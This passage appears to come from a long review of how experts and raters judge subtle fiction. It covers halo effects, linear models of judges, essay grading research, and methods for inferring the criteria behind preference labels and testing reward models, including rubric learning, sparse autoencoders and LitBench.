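Over all 14 tests, the difference between sources alone would produce an average kappa of about 0.40, and the reported average is 0.41. So there is little sign that the experts agreed about which of two stories from the same source, whether the *New Yorker* or GPT-4, did better on a given test. Originality of theme is the clearest exception. These estimates are noisy because there were only 12 stories from each source. Nearly every professional story also passed the subtext test, which left little variation for the experts to agree about, though a scale with more than two points might have revealed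 some. The study is good evidence that experts can recognise a large difference in subtext, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they can recognise small ones.

### When fourteen marks are really one

The experts agreed more on how many tests a story passed than on whether it passed a particular test. The correlation between one expert's total and another's was 0.69. Chakrabarty and colleagues take this as support for adding up the test results, and they recommend that one expert administer the whole set.

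Adding up the verdicts should have raised agreement more than that, though. If each expert's departures from the average verdict were independent from test to test, most of them would cancel in the total. With the published pass rates, the experts' totals would then correlate at about 0.89, even if the experts agreed only about the source. The lower figure suggests that an expert's departures tended to go in the same direction, so an expert who was harsher than the others on a story's pacing was usually harsher on its characters too.

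Some experts may have been strict. Another likely cause is the halo effect, in which a judge's general impression affects the marks for separate qualities. For example, a reader who likes a story's narrator may well think better of its pacing too. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the effect in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of soldiers on separate traits, such as physique and leadership, correlated more strongly than he thought the traits themselves could.

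Marks can correlate without a halo effect, since people who write good dialogue often write good endings. A researcher can separate the two explanations by giving each question to a different reader, because a reader who marks only the ending can't carry an overall impression over to other marks. The recommended procedure, in which one expert answers the whole set, gives more reproducible totals but gives a developer less reason to treat the 14 marks as 14 separate facts about the story.

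The halo effect can also make the fitted weights misleading. If a general impression drives every mark, each criterion will predict the verdict reasonably well by itself, and the regression will have little basis for separating their effects. The weights may then reflect which question the rater answered most carefully more than what makes the story good.

### Models that beat the judge they copy

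A researcher can try to infer how much weight an expert gives each criterion from the expert's overall verdicts, without asking for a mark on each one. The expert judges many cases, each described by the same set of measurements, and the researcher fits a linear regression that predicts the verdicts from the measurements. Psychologists call this policy capturing. Paul Hoffman, who helped establish the method in 1960, called such models "paramorphic", meaning that a weighted average can reproduce a judge's verdicts even if the judge never computes one.

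Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used the method on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had read the personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients, with 11 scores per profile, and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg fitted a regression to each psychologist's ratings without using the patients' diagnoses, then compared both the ratings and the regression's predictions with those diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.28, compared with 0.31 for the typical regression's predictions.

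It seems odd that a copy could be more accurate than the original. Goldberg explains it with an equation that splits a judge's accuracy into two parts:

judge's accuracy = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

model's accuracy = G × R_e

R_e is how well the best linear formula predicts the diagnoses, and R_s is how well a linear formula predicts the judge's ratings. G is the correlation between the predictions of those two formulas. C measures whether the judge's departures from the second formula predict anything about the diagnoses that the first formula misses.

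For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, R_e was 0.46, R_s was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The model's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Because the psychologist's ratings don't follow the formula consistently, their accuracy falls by 0.07 to about 0.24, which is 77% of the model's. The second part of the equation adds about 0.05 for noticing real patterns that no weighted sum contains. The total of 0.29 differs slightly from the reported 0.28 because Goldberg's figures are averages over psychologists.

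When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, their individual slips largely cancelled. The average correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, against 0.33 for a linear model of that average. So the psychologists had some skill that a weighted sum couldn't capture, but in a single psychologist, inconsistency outweighed it.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) casts doubt on whether the judges' weights contributed anything. Dawes and a colleague took the same kinds of prediction problem and replaced the fitted weights with random ones, keeping only the right direction for each measurement. In one problem, 80 students at the University of Illinois had predicted the first-year grades of 90 graduate students from 10 measurements. The judges' accuracy averaged 0.33, and the models fitted to their predictions averaged 0.50. Random weights averaged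 0.51, and equal weights reached 0.60. The judges knew which measurements counted in a student's favour, but the weights fitted to their predictions were no more accurate than random ones.

Dawes summarizes the research as showing that people are good at choosing what information to look at and coding it, but bad at combining it. In one of his examples, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each, and then gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had recorded did.

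This is the best argument for having people score criteria and letting a formula add up the scores, but it depends on each criterion affecting the result in the same direction, whatever the values of the others. Linear models work well under that condition. In another experiment that Dawes cites, people estimated the values of ellipses, which the experimenters had calculated by multiplying size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the products. Every term in that rule is an interaction, yet an equally weighted sum of the three features correlated 0.97 with the true values, because more of any feature always raised the value. The judges' estimates correlated 0.84. The example of restraint and cues doesn't meet the condition, so a sum could capture subtlety only if someone had first coded restraint and cues together.

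### What taste has in place of an outcome

Each of these results depends on something outside the judge, such as a diagnosis, a grade or a date of death. Goldberg proposed his method for situations where nobody has such data, but to test it he had to use patients whose diagnoses were already on file. Dawes also defended linear formulas for goals that nobody can measure, such as how fulfilled a graduate student will be in their profession decades later. He argued that people can still name the likely predictors and say whether each goes with a higher or lower outcome.

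When an editor chooses the subtler of two stories, there is no later outcome to check the choice against. If the editor's verdict is itself the standard, the editor matches it perfectly and no model can do better. A regression fitted to the editor's verdicts also can't separate mistakes from good judgment when the editor departs from its formula. The editor might depart from it once out of tiredness and once after noticing that the glasses on the windowsill belonged to a dead man, and the model discards both departures. Discarding departures improved accuracy overall for most of Goldberg's psychologists, but a researcher needs outcomes to learn this. Without them, the researcher can tell only that the model's verdicts are more consistent than the editor's.

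One partial substitute is to have the editor judge the same stories again some weeks later, because departures that recur are more likely to reflect taste than fatigue. Another is to judge each member of a panel against the panel's average verdict, but that would reward editors for agreeing with their colleagues and penalise an editor who sees something the rest have missed.

Weights fitted to an expert's verdicts are also poor evidence of what the expert cares about. Suppose one editor gives control twice the weight of originality and another does the reverse. By Dawes's calculation, their scores will still correlate at 0.80 if the two qualities are uncorrelated. The editors would mostly buy the same stories despite disagreeing sharply about what matters in fiction. A rubric can therefore predict well even when its weights are badly chosen, so good predictions can't show that the weights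 are right.

### Grading essays

Essay markers have no outside outcome to check their marks against either, and education researchers have had to work with the markers' disagreement. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), a study for the Educational Testing Service, Diederich, French and Carlton had 53 readers grade 300 papers by first-year college students on a nine-point scale. The readers included English teachers, scientists, lawyers, editors and business executives. The researchers gave them no common standard because they wanted to find out how the readers differed.

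The readers disagreed so much that 94% of the papers received at least seven of the nine possible grades, and every paper received at least five. The median correlation between two readers' grades was 0.31. More than half of the variation in grades was either random or peculiar to one reader.

The researchers then used factor analysis, which looks for groups of readers whose grades rise and fall together. They found substantial agreement on general merit, plus five "schools of thought" that accounted for most of the systematic differences. *Paul B. Diederich?* (Haswell, 2014) lists the five factors as ideas, mechanics, organisation, wording and flavour. A smaller, earlier study at the same institution, *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers* (Torgerson and Green, 1950), had similar results. Torgerson and Green compared 20 readers on 38 essays and found one large general factor, plus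 three weak group factors that they warned might be due to chance.

Because readers belong to different schools of thought, a high noise ceiling does not show that they share a standard. If any two readers correlate at 0.31, the average grade from five readers should correlate at about 0.69 with the average from another five, and averages of 20 at about 0.90. Even at 0.90, the average could be a stable blend of grades from people who reward ideas and people who reward polish. Collecting more labels averages out the random disagreement but not this mixture, and a panel with more readers who reward polish would produce a different, equally stable blend.

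Diederich later turned the factors into a marking scale with eight weighted criteria, which researchers used for more than two decades. Several writing scholars, Haswell once among them, criticised the 1961 study as reductive. In a later, kinder essay, Haswell points out that Diederich meant the scale as a "common vocabulary" for teachers trying to resolve their differences, not as a way to give a paper a single score. A criterion can serve the first purpose without serving the second. For example, two editors might discover that one is marking flavour and the other organisation, yet still disagree about the story.

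Other researchers started from overall marks and tried to recover the criteria behind them. *Perceptions of Writing Skills* reports a study of essays from a December 1979 College Board test, which already had overall marks. In September 1980, readers scored 20 characteristics of each essay. Features of the whole piece, such as organisation, supporting evidence and originality of ideas, influenced the overall marks more than syntax or vocabulary did. The characteristic scores came later, so they can't have influenced the overall marks. But the September readers could still have formed a general impression of each essay and let it affect all 20 scores.

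*The Impact of Essay Features on Initial Impressions and Final Assessments* (Gardiner, 2004) describes the charge that markers who give a single overall grade read hastily and base the grade on their first impression. If that is right, the opening paragraph of a story may influence a preference label far more than its length would suggest. Having to answer separate questions could make markers read more closely, or they could answer all 14 questions to fit their first impression.

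### Choosing the better of two

In comparative judgement, judges pick the better of two pieces of work, as raters do when they supply preference labels, and give no marks. The Bradley-Terry model or a similar model then turns their choices into a scale. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone developed the theory in the 1920s, and education researchers later applied it to essays.

Comparing essays has a clear advantage over marking them by criteria when judges differ in strictness, because a harsh marker and a lenient one can give the same two essays different grades and still agree on which is better. Judges who compare also give only one verdict, so their impression on one criterion can't affect their marks on others. But irrelevant features such as neat handwriting can still sway their choice, and a student can't tell from the choice what to improve.

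The method of pairing essays can inflate the high reliability that education researchers often report for comparative judgement. To save time, some systems choose each new pair based on the results so far, matching essays that seem close in quality. Tom Bramley, an examinations researcher in Cambridge, found that this adaptive pairing can push the reported reliability well above its true value, because the early results, including accidental ones, determine which comparisons judges make later.

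Thompson writes in *Criteria for Grading Student Writing Quality* that English teachers could agree when they sorted papers quickly by general impression, but nobody knew which qualities the sorting was based on. This agreement doesn't necessarily contradict the wide spread of grades that Diederich and colleagues found in 1961, because their readers came from six fields and had no shared instructions.

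Criteria can also favour work that is merely competent. Park (2026), in *Creative Writing and AI*, recalls chairing the judges of a 2024 student short-story contest that allowed entries by people, language models, or both together. The judges read 41 entries without knowing how they had been made. All four stories written entirely by a model finished in the middle of the ranking. Park thinks this is because models do well at the things rubrics reward, such as tidy organisation and realistic dialogue. This is one judge's account of four stories, and no second panel judged without guidelines, so it can't establish that the rubric was responsible. But it would fit with a rubric in which the qualities that are easiest to write down as criteria dominate the total score.

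### When giving reasons changes the preference

The studies so far assume that a preference exists before anyone asks about its parts. Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler tested that assumption in 1991, in *Thinking Too Much*. They had college students taste and rate several strawberry jams, and asked some of them to analyse why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it. These students agreed less with a panel of trained tasters than the others did.

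Their second experiment is closer to scoring with a rubric. Students chose among college courses after reading descriptions and other students' evaluations. Some analysed the reasons for their preferences, and others rated every piece of information about every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither.

Wilson and Schooler proposed a different mechanism for each task. People who look for reasons settle on whatever is plausible and easy to put into words, then adjust their preference to fit. People who rate every attribute find something good and something bad in each option, so the options seem more alike. A rater who scores a story on 14 criteria could suffer from either problem. "Nothing much happens" is an easy reason to give against Ruth's windowsill, and it might displace a response to the glasses that the rater felt but couldn't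 explain.

Students needn't like the jams that experts like, so a preference that changes after analysis may still be genuine. Wilson, Schooler and several colleagues addressed this in 1993 by letting students choose a poster to take home. Those who first analysed their reasons tended to choose different posters, and some weeks later they were less satisfied with their choices than the other students were. The standard was the students' own later opinion, which is a better test for matters of taste than agreement with experts.

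These were mostly small experiments on American undergraduates with no special training in describing the things they were asked about. Wilson's earlier work on attitudes found that giving reasons was less disruptive for people who knew the subject well. An experienced editor has a vocabulary for restraint and pacing, and may be able to give a reason without it distorting their judgement. The risk is probably greater for a paid rater who reads fiction occasionally and is new to the rubric. Giving reasons can also help when a judgement depends on facts that a quick reader would miss, such as whether a summary is accurate.

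The order of questions therefore matters when a developer collects labels. In the short-story study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, the experts ranked the four stories by personal preference only after answering all 14 questions about each. They put the *New Yorker* story first 89% of the time, and with such a large gap in quality, the questions probably changed few first-place rankings. With two closely matched stories, answering the questions first might help create the rater's preference, and the criteria would then predict that preference well partly for that reason.

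Asking for the preference first protects the first comparison better than later ones, because a rater who has just answered a question about subtext may look for it in the next story. Using separate groups avoids this problem. One group only chooses, another only scores the criteria, and the developer fits the second group's scores to the first group's choices. The disadvantage is that the scores and choices come from different people. If readers of fiction disagree as much as the essay readers did in 1961, poor predictions could reflect differences between the groups rather than anything missing from the criteria.

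Scoring may also improve the preference. A rater who has to look for subtext may notice the glasses for the first time and prefer the implied version for a good reason. To find out, a developer could randomly assign raters to choose with or without scoring the criteria, then ask everyone to reread the stories and choose again a few weeks later without criteria. If the raters who scored the criteria change their minds more often, the scoring probably distorted their first choice. If the others move towards the scorers' original choices, the criteria probably helped people see what they would have come to prefer anyway.

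## Methods for finding the features behind existing preference labels

A developer can choose the order of the questions only when collecting new labels. Public datasets already hold hundreds of thousands of preference labels from raters who gave no reasons. Researchers have to use the chosen and rejected texts to infer what those raters were responding to.

Some methods have a language model describe how the preferred and rejected texts differ. Others look for statistical patterns first and then name them. Both can easily produce a plausible list of features, but showing that the raters' choices depended on those features is much harder.

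### Asking a language model what sets the chosen texts apart

In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles and a language model applies them to produce preference labels. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) reverses this, starting from the labels and looking for a short list of principles that would reproduce them. A language model reads pairs of texts and proposes candidate principles. An embedding model, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that similar sentences get similar numbers, groups the candidates, and the method keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each remaining principle to the labelled pairs, and the method discards those that match the labels poorly. The goal is:

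best constitution = the list c of at most n principles that maximises agreement(original labels, labels from model M using c)

Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of labels match. The limit n stops the constitution from becoming a list of special cases, one for each pair. The result also depends on M, because a model that already tends to choose concise answers will often agree with raters who like them, whatever principles it is given. The useful comparison is therefore with M's agreement without a constitution.

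*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) produces a separate rubric for each prompt. A language model sees the prompt and both responses, and lists the explicit requirements and less tangible qualities that separate the chosen response from the rejected one. The method keeps a rubric only if a judge using it picks the response that the rater chose. Liu and colleagues then train one model to write rubrics from the prompt alone and another to apply them, and report higher accuracy than reward models of similar size. *CDRRM* (2026) has a model compare the two responses on several dimensions and identify the differences that seem to have decided the choice before the rubric is written. It reports that training the rubric writer on about 3,000 examples was enough for an untuned judge to outperform fine-tuned reward models.

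The criteria in a rubric have to predict choices that the language model hasn't seen. A model that has been shown which text won can always produce a reason, much like the students who settled on whatever reasons were easy to put into words. Checking the rubric against the same pair won't expose a bad reason. For example, "The story mentions a windowsill" would pick the right passage about Ruth every time but wouldn't help with other stories.

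### A worked example

In this invented example, a researcher has 40 labelled pairs of short stories, and a language model has read them and proposed three criteria. A judge marks whether each story meets each criterion. A criterion can help explain a choice only when exactly one story in the pair meets it, so the table counts only those pairs.

| Criterion | Pairs where only one story meets it | Times readers chose that story | Weight |
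|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings go unnamed where the text gives cues to them | 20 | 16 | 1.39 |
| The ending leaves a question open | 20 | 12 | 0.41 |
| Most sentences are short | 24 | 12 | dropped |

The researcher drops the criterion about short sentences because readers chose the story with short sentences exactly half the time. If no pair differs on both of the other criteria, the Bradley-Terry weights are the logarithms of the odds, ln(16/4) = 1.39 and ln(12/8) = 0.41. Real pairs usually differ on several criteria at once, so the researcher would need a computer to fit the weights.

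In a new pair, story A implies its characters' feelings but resolves every question, while story B names its characters' feelings but leaves a question open.

difference in reward = 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98

sigmoid(0.98) ≈ 0.73

The weighted criteria predict that 73% of readers will choose story A. With equal weights, the stories would tie. The researcher makes a prediction for every held-out pair and compares the accuracy with that of a scalar reward model trained on the same labels. If the criteria predict 68% of pairs correctly and the scalar model predicts 74%, the scalar model has learned something that the criteria lack, although it could be a confound.

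### Fitting weights to a large bank of criteria

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, apply the same idea to 36,591 pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences between answers to general, coding, multilingual and science prompts. A language model proposes criteria that tell the two answers apart, and the method merges near-duplicates into a shared bank. For each criterion, a judge compares the answers and gives a number from −1.25 to 1.25. Most of this number depends on whether each answer passes, and the remaining 0.25 on which one is better. The score for a pair is:

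margin = sum over criteria of (relevance to the prompt × weight × judge's comparison)

A small network computes each criterion's relevance from the words in the prompt, and most criteria get a relevance of zero. In fiction, emotion words could then count differently in a fairy tale than in a contemporary story, if the prompt mentioned the genre. This would not help with Walton's problem when nothing in the prompt indicates that a passage is a parody.

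After each round of fitting, Sun and colleagues look for pairs that the score gets wrong or only narrowly right. A language model proposes new criteria for these pairs and writes new answers meant to be plausible but worse than the chosen one. After three rounds, the bank held about a thousand criteria, and the method uses six for each prompt.

| Method | Accuracy on RubricBench | Average accuracy on general benchmarks |
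|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar reward model | 61.0% | 90.3% |
| Judge with no rubric | 55.2% | 87.0% |
| Judge that writes its own rubric | 59.0% | 78.5% |
| Support Vector Rubrics | 82.8% | 87.2% |
| Judge with human-written rubrics | 83.1% | not reported |

RubricBench consists of pairs selected for surface cues that often mislead judges. Learned criteria help a judge a lot on these pairs, but on general benchmarks they raise its accuracy by only 0.2 points and leave it 3 points behind the scalar model. Subtle fiction may be more like RubricBench, since the weaker story can look polished. But RubricBench covers chat, instruction following, science, code and safety, where a decisive criterion is often as plain as whether the answer did what the user asked. Its results are therefore little evidence of whether a bank of criteria could distinguish controlled writing from flat writing.

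When Sun and colleagues asked the language model what makes a good response, instead of what distinguishes two responses, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 73.5%. When they gave all six selected criteria equal weight, it fell to 64.3%. Dawes found that equal weights did as well as fitted ones or better. The difference may be because people had already picked Dawes's measurements as relevant, whereas a language model wrote most of this bank and some of the six criteria may barely matter for a given prompt. Fitting the weights is partly a way of choosing what to look at, which Dawes thought people should do.

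*VisionReward* (Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of weighted sum for images and videos. People answered yes-or-no questions about composition, quality, emotion and other properties, and the researchers trained a model to answer them. They then fitted weights on the answers to predict people's overall preferences. The weighted sum predicted preferences between videos 17.2% better than VideoScore, an earlier model trained on people's ratings. Questions about composition and emotion already contain aesthetic judgements, so this result is compatible with Sibley's argument. It shows that a model can learn to apply some aesthetic terms enough like people do for a weighted sum of its answers to help predict their preferences.

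### Dimensions without names

The weights can also differ between raters. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), Shenfeld and colleagues assume that everyone's preferences combine the same few underlying scores in different proportions:

reward for a user = sum over dimensions of (user's weight × text's score on that dimension)

The method learns both the scores and each user's weights from records of which user preferred which response. It can estimate a new user's weights from about ten comparisons. In a test with people, responses chosen this way beat GPT-4o's default responses 67% of the time. For fiction, the method could separate readers who like plain statement from readers who like implication, instead of averaging their preferences into one standard.

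The dimensions come without names, and the labels don't determine what to call them. Suppose a reader's reward is 0.8 times a story's restraint plus 0.2 times its clarity. Another researcher could instead use restraint plus clarity and restraint minus clarity as the dimensions, with weights of 0.5 and 0.3 for the same reader. Both descriptions give every story the same reward, so collecting more labels wouldn't help anyone choose between them. Diederich and colleagues had a similar freedom when they named the factors behind their readers' grades.

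### Sparse autoencoders on texts

One way to choose between equivalent descriptions is to prefer features that are each active in only a few texts. A sparse autoencoder does this by rewriting a list of numbers as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. The input might be the embedding of a story, or the internal state of a language model that has just read it. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, use this version:

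z = TopK(W_enc × (x − b))

x̂ = W_dec × z + b

Here x is the input, and training sets the values in W_enc, W_dec and b. TopK keeps the K largest entries and replaces the rest with zero. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible, so the few remaining entries of z have to contain most of the information in x. Each entry of z corresponds to a feature, and its size shows how active that feature is. A researcher, or more often a language model, reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and names it after what they share.

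*HypotheSAEs* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) explains labels using features from a sparse autoencoder trained on text embeddings. A regression selects the few features that best predict an outcome, such as whether readers clicked on a headline. A language model then names the selected features, and each name becomes a hypothesis to test on held-out texts. Because selection comes before naming, the method can find features that nobody would have thought to propose.

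*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to preference labels. It applies the autoencoder to the difference between the two responses' embeddings, which largely cancels out whatever the responses share. A logistic regression then estimates how each feature affects the choice. The two steps separate what a dataset can measure from what its raters preferred. If both stories in every pair are equally restrained, the labels can't show whether readers like restraint, however many there are.

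*What's In My Human Feedback?* finds that, across seven datasets, a small number of features account for most of what black-box models can predict about the labels. The same feature can have opposite effects on preferences in different datasets. Movva and colleagues report that Reddit users preferred informality and jokes, while annotators for HH-RLHF and PRISM disliked them. A model trained on all three datasets together might learn that jokes hardly matter, which would be wrong for each group. On another dataset, giving each annotator separate weights for the subjective features improved prediction.

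Jokes and informality are much easier to detect than subtlety. The features can only reflect differences that the embedding captures, and many embedding models learn mainly to place texts on similar subjects close together. The two passages about Ruth both describe a widow in a kitchen. An embedding may well reflect the word "grief" in one passage, but it is less likely to reflect the fact that the glasses stay where they are in the other.

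### Features inside a reward model

A reward model's internal state may be a better place to look for these features, since the model has already learned to predict preferences. An earlier forum post, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, describes training autoencoders on a 7-billion-parameter reward model and finding the features that raised or lowered its scores most. Zhang and colleagues build the autoencoder into the reward model and call the combined model SARM.

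One method first trains an autoencoder on hidden states from halfway through the layers of a Llama 3 model, using 50 million sequences of web text. It uses only the state at the end of each sequence, with the aim of finding features of whole passages rather than single words. It then discards the later layers, freezes the part of the autoencoder that produces the features, and trains the earlier layers and a weight for each feature on about 80,000 preference pairs. The reward is the weighted sum of the active features. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this gives 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once. Anyone can list the terms behind a score, though 192 terms are a lot to read.

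On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, SARM scores 73.6, compared with 71.8 for an earlier Skywork scalar model. Most of the lead comes from one category, which uses questions with several equally good answers. On the other five categories, SARM averages 72.4 and the scalar model 71.7. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4, so the features seem to help. The features they describe concern calculation, ethics, offensive language and harmful advice, and the benchmark has no category for fiction.

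### Predicting what a model will learn from labels

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used a language model's own features to predict how a preference dataset would change the model. They studied Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 pairs, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model on labelled pairs without a separate reward model.

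Their main method first clusters features that tend to be active together. It then groups response pairs by topic, regardless of which response the rater chose. Within each group, it measures how much more often a cluster's features are active in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones, and subtracts the same difference for the rest of the dataset. The subtraction is needed because chosen responses may be longer overall and so activate more features of every kind.

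Bhalla and colleagues then trained the model and measured how much each cluster had changed in the model's writing. The predictions accounted for most of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.9). A second method looks for features that separate chosen from rejected responses only for particular kinds of prompt. It was less accurate (R² = 0.58), partly because some of these groups make up only about 0.1% of the data. But it is better suited to fiction, where the same feature can help in one genre and hurt in another.

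This second method found a cluster of requests for crude comic fan fiction. In the examples that Bhalla and colleagues print, the chosen response is a story and the rejected one is a refusal. Such labels don't show which of two stories is better, but a reward model trained on them could still come to favour whatever the chosen stories have in common.

### Checking the name of a feature

A feature's name is a guess based on the texts that activate it most, and it can overstate how well the feature matches the named concept. Zhang and colleagues name one SARM feature "Ethical considerations", but one of its three examples is a polite closing line inviting further questions. The examples for a feature about derogatory and offensive language include a mild joke about tourists in a bar, and advice to live frugally and move house often. Each feature may respond to several unrelated things, or to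 something the examples share that its name doesn't describe.

*SparseRM* (2025), which presents another reward model built on sparse autoencoder features, lists the ten most prominent features for a dataset of true and false answers. It counts four of them as related to judging whether a statement is correct. The feature names come from a public database of feature descriptions and include "WRONG, untrue remarks" and "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling". The second name could fit a feature that helps to detect falsehood or one that responds to a playful tone.

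A stricter test is to give a person or a language model only the feature's name, have them mark new texts, and compare the marks with the feature's activity. *HypotheSAEs* uses this kind of comparison to choose between candidate names. The new texts have to include some that would be marked differently under different names. For example, a feature named "restraint" might actually be active whenever a passage contains no emotion words. Both descriptions fit the passage in which Ruth wipes around the glasses. The sentence "She wiped the windowsill", with no other cues, would help to tell them apart, because it contains no emotion words but wouldn't be marked as restraint by a judge who thinks restraint requires something held back.

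### Checking on new samples

Searching through many candidate features will turn up some that fit the labels by chance. In the worked example, readers chose the story with the open ending in 12 of 20 pairs and the story with unnamed feelings in 16. A criterion unrelated to their choices would match at least 12 pairs about 25% of the time and at least 16 about 0.6% of the time. Out of 1,000 irrelevant criteria, then, roughly 250 would do at least as well as the open ending, and about six would do at least as well as the unnamed feelings. Testing the selected criteria on new pairs removes most of these chance matches, provided that nobody used the new pairs to propose or select criteria.

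Bhalla and colleagues keep a result from their main method only if it points in the same direction in both halves of the data. This filter is weak by itself, since noise would pass half the time, but they also rank the results by size.

The features may not recur between training runs either. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders twice on the same data, changing only the random starting values. In one large pair, trained on Llama 3, only about 30% of the features appeared in both. The rest may still be meaningful, because two autoencoders can divide the same information differently. But it would be a mistake to treat one autoencoder's features as a full list of the qualities in a text.

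Criteria written in words are easier to move between models. Sun and colleagues gave their bank of criteria, without changing it, to four other judges, whose accuracy on RubricBench ranged from 77.4% to 82.4%. So the criteria did not depend on quirks of the judge they had used in training.

But high accuracy doesn't mean that the bank contains the raters' reasons. Its accuracy almost equals that of the human-written rubrics, yet Sun and colleagues found that the two disagreed on 26.8% of the 1,147 pairs. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would have disagreed on about 28%. Only about a fifth of each set's mistakes were shared, so at least one set must be leaving out reasons that matter. In one case, a user wanted help polishing a personal statement, and the learned criteria ranked a tidy list of suggestions above a revised statement because none of them covered whether the response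 had done the task.

### Changing one feature at a time

A feature can predict the labels without causing them. If restrained stories also tend to have fewer adjectives, either feature will predict the labels. To find out whether one of them affects the labels, a researcher has to change it and leave the other alone.

Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of the SARM feature most closely associated with safety. Scores for safe responses to dangerous requests rose, and other scores hardly changed. The reward is a weighted sum of features, so changing one weight can only affect the scores of texts in which that feature is active. The experiment therefore shows where the feature is active, but not that it represents safety or that the human raters cared about it.

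Editing the text is a more direct test. Adding "Her grief was overwhelming" to the passage about the glasses makes it state the feeling more openly, and comparing a reward model's scores before and after shows whether this affects the score. But the addition also makes the passage longer, which could itself change the score. *RATE* (Reber et al., 2024) addresses this problem by having a language model rewrite each text to change one attribute, then rewrite the result to change it back. The two rewrites are compared with each other rather than with the original, so accidental changes from rewriting tend to cancel. Even a perfect edit tests only the reward model, so finding out whether readers respond to the same feature requires showing them both versions.

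Changing one feature during training is harder still. Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop a model from learning one formatting habit at a time, such as bold text, emoji or tables. Most of their methods also reduced the other habits, as if they acted on heavy formatting in general. Sparse autoencoder features were more selective but reduced formatting less overall. Bhalla and colleagues had assumed that a reward is a sum of independent concepts, and they conclude that their main failures came where this assumption did not hold. The assumption would also fail for restraint and cues.

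Removing the fan-fiction pairs from the data didn't reduce the behaviour either. On a seven-point scale for the typical features of these stories, the model scored 3.26 before preference training and 3.87 after it. When Bhalla and colleagues filtered out the whole cluster before training, the score was 3.91. The cluster was a real pattern in the labels, but it wasn't the main cause of the behaviour. They suspect that other examples, including a larger group of similar stories from an earlier stage of training, encouraged the same writing.

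They had more success making a model's creative writing more poetic. They had the model answer 240 questions under instructions to be poetic and under instructions to be the opposite, and used the difference between its average internal states in the two cases as a measure of "poetic". They then trained on the full dataset, but adjusted the loss for about 6,400 pairs in which the chosen response was creative writing. This technique, called reward shaping, makes the model learn more from a pair when the chosen response is more poetic than the rejected one, and less when it is less poetic.

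The model's stories and poems became less formulaic and had more imagery and metaphor, while its other answers barely changed. On a creative-writing benchmark judged by a language model, its rating was 40 Elo points higher than with ordinary training. Elo ratings are Bradley-Terry scores on a different scale, and a 40-point lead means winning about 56% of comparisons.

This is good evidence that a developer can adjust one broad quality of style without doing much damage elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the labels, because Bhalla and colleagues picked "poetic" themselves rather than finding it in raters' choices. The judge may also just reward metaphor. A model that learned to be more poetic could add a sighing kettle and a windowsill heavy with absence to the passage about Ruth, and lose the restraint that made it work.

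## Tests of reward models on held-out writing preferences

A reward model is useful for subtle fiction only if it can detect when a story stops being restrained. Researchers rarely test this directly. They usually measure how accurately a model predicts held-out human choices between two texts, and the results depend heavily on who made the choices and what they compared.

### Votes on Reddit stories

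*LitBench* uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to prompts and readers upvote the ones they like. It pairs stories written for the same prompt and counts the one with more upvotes as preferred. It uses 43,827 pairs from before 2023 for training and 2,480 later pairs for testing.

The researchers tried to remove two confounds, posting time and length. Older stories have had longer to collect votes, so they kept only pairs in which the more popular story was posted later. The more popular story was also longer in 65% of pairs, so they discarded pairs until it was equally likely to be longer or shorter. This filtering mattered more than the amount of data. Small scalar models trained on at least several hundred thousand pairs with less filtering did worse than one trained on the 43,827 filtered pairs. Accuracy levelled off at 65% without the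 filter for posting time. With that filter but not the one for length, it levelled off at 70%, and the model usually preferred the longer story.

| Model | Accuracy on LitBench |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained judge | 58% |
| GPT-4.1, untrained judge | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, best untrained judge | 73% |
| Scalar reward model, trained on the pairs | 78% |
| Generative reward model, verdict only | 78% |
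| Generative reward model, reasoning first | 72% |

These figures are from 2025, and newer judges may do better. The researchers wrote several prompts for the untrained judges, some asking which story was better and others asking which would get more upvotes, and used whichever worked best for each family of models. Even with this help, every untrained judge they tested did worse than a trained model with 8 billion parameters. Whether the trained model gave a number or a letter made almost no difference.

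It is hard to say how close 78% is to the noise ceiling. Upvotes don't show how often two readers of the same pair would agree, and many voters may have read only one of the stories. In the closest pairs the filter allowed, one story had 14 upvotes and the other had 10, which is weak evidence that readers preferred the first.

To find out what voters preferred, the researchers read 50 pairs. The preferred stories often had a twist or a clever joke, and the rejected ones were often dry or confusing. In one winning story of about 50 words, a singer bows to thunderous applause, then opens the shampoo. A model that learns to predict these votes learns something about what readers enjoy, but that may not help it judge writing like the example of Ruth's windowsill, which has no twist.

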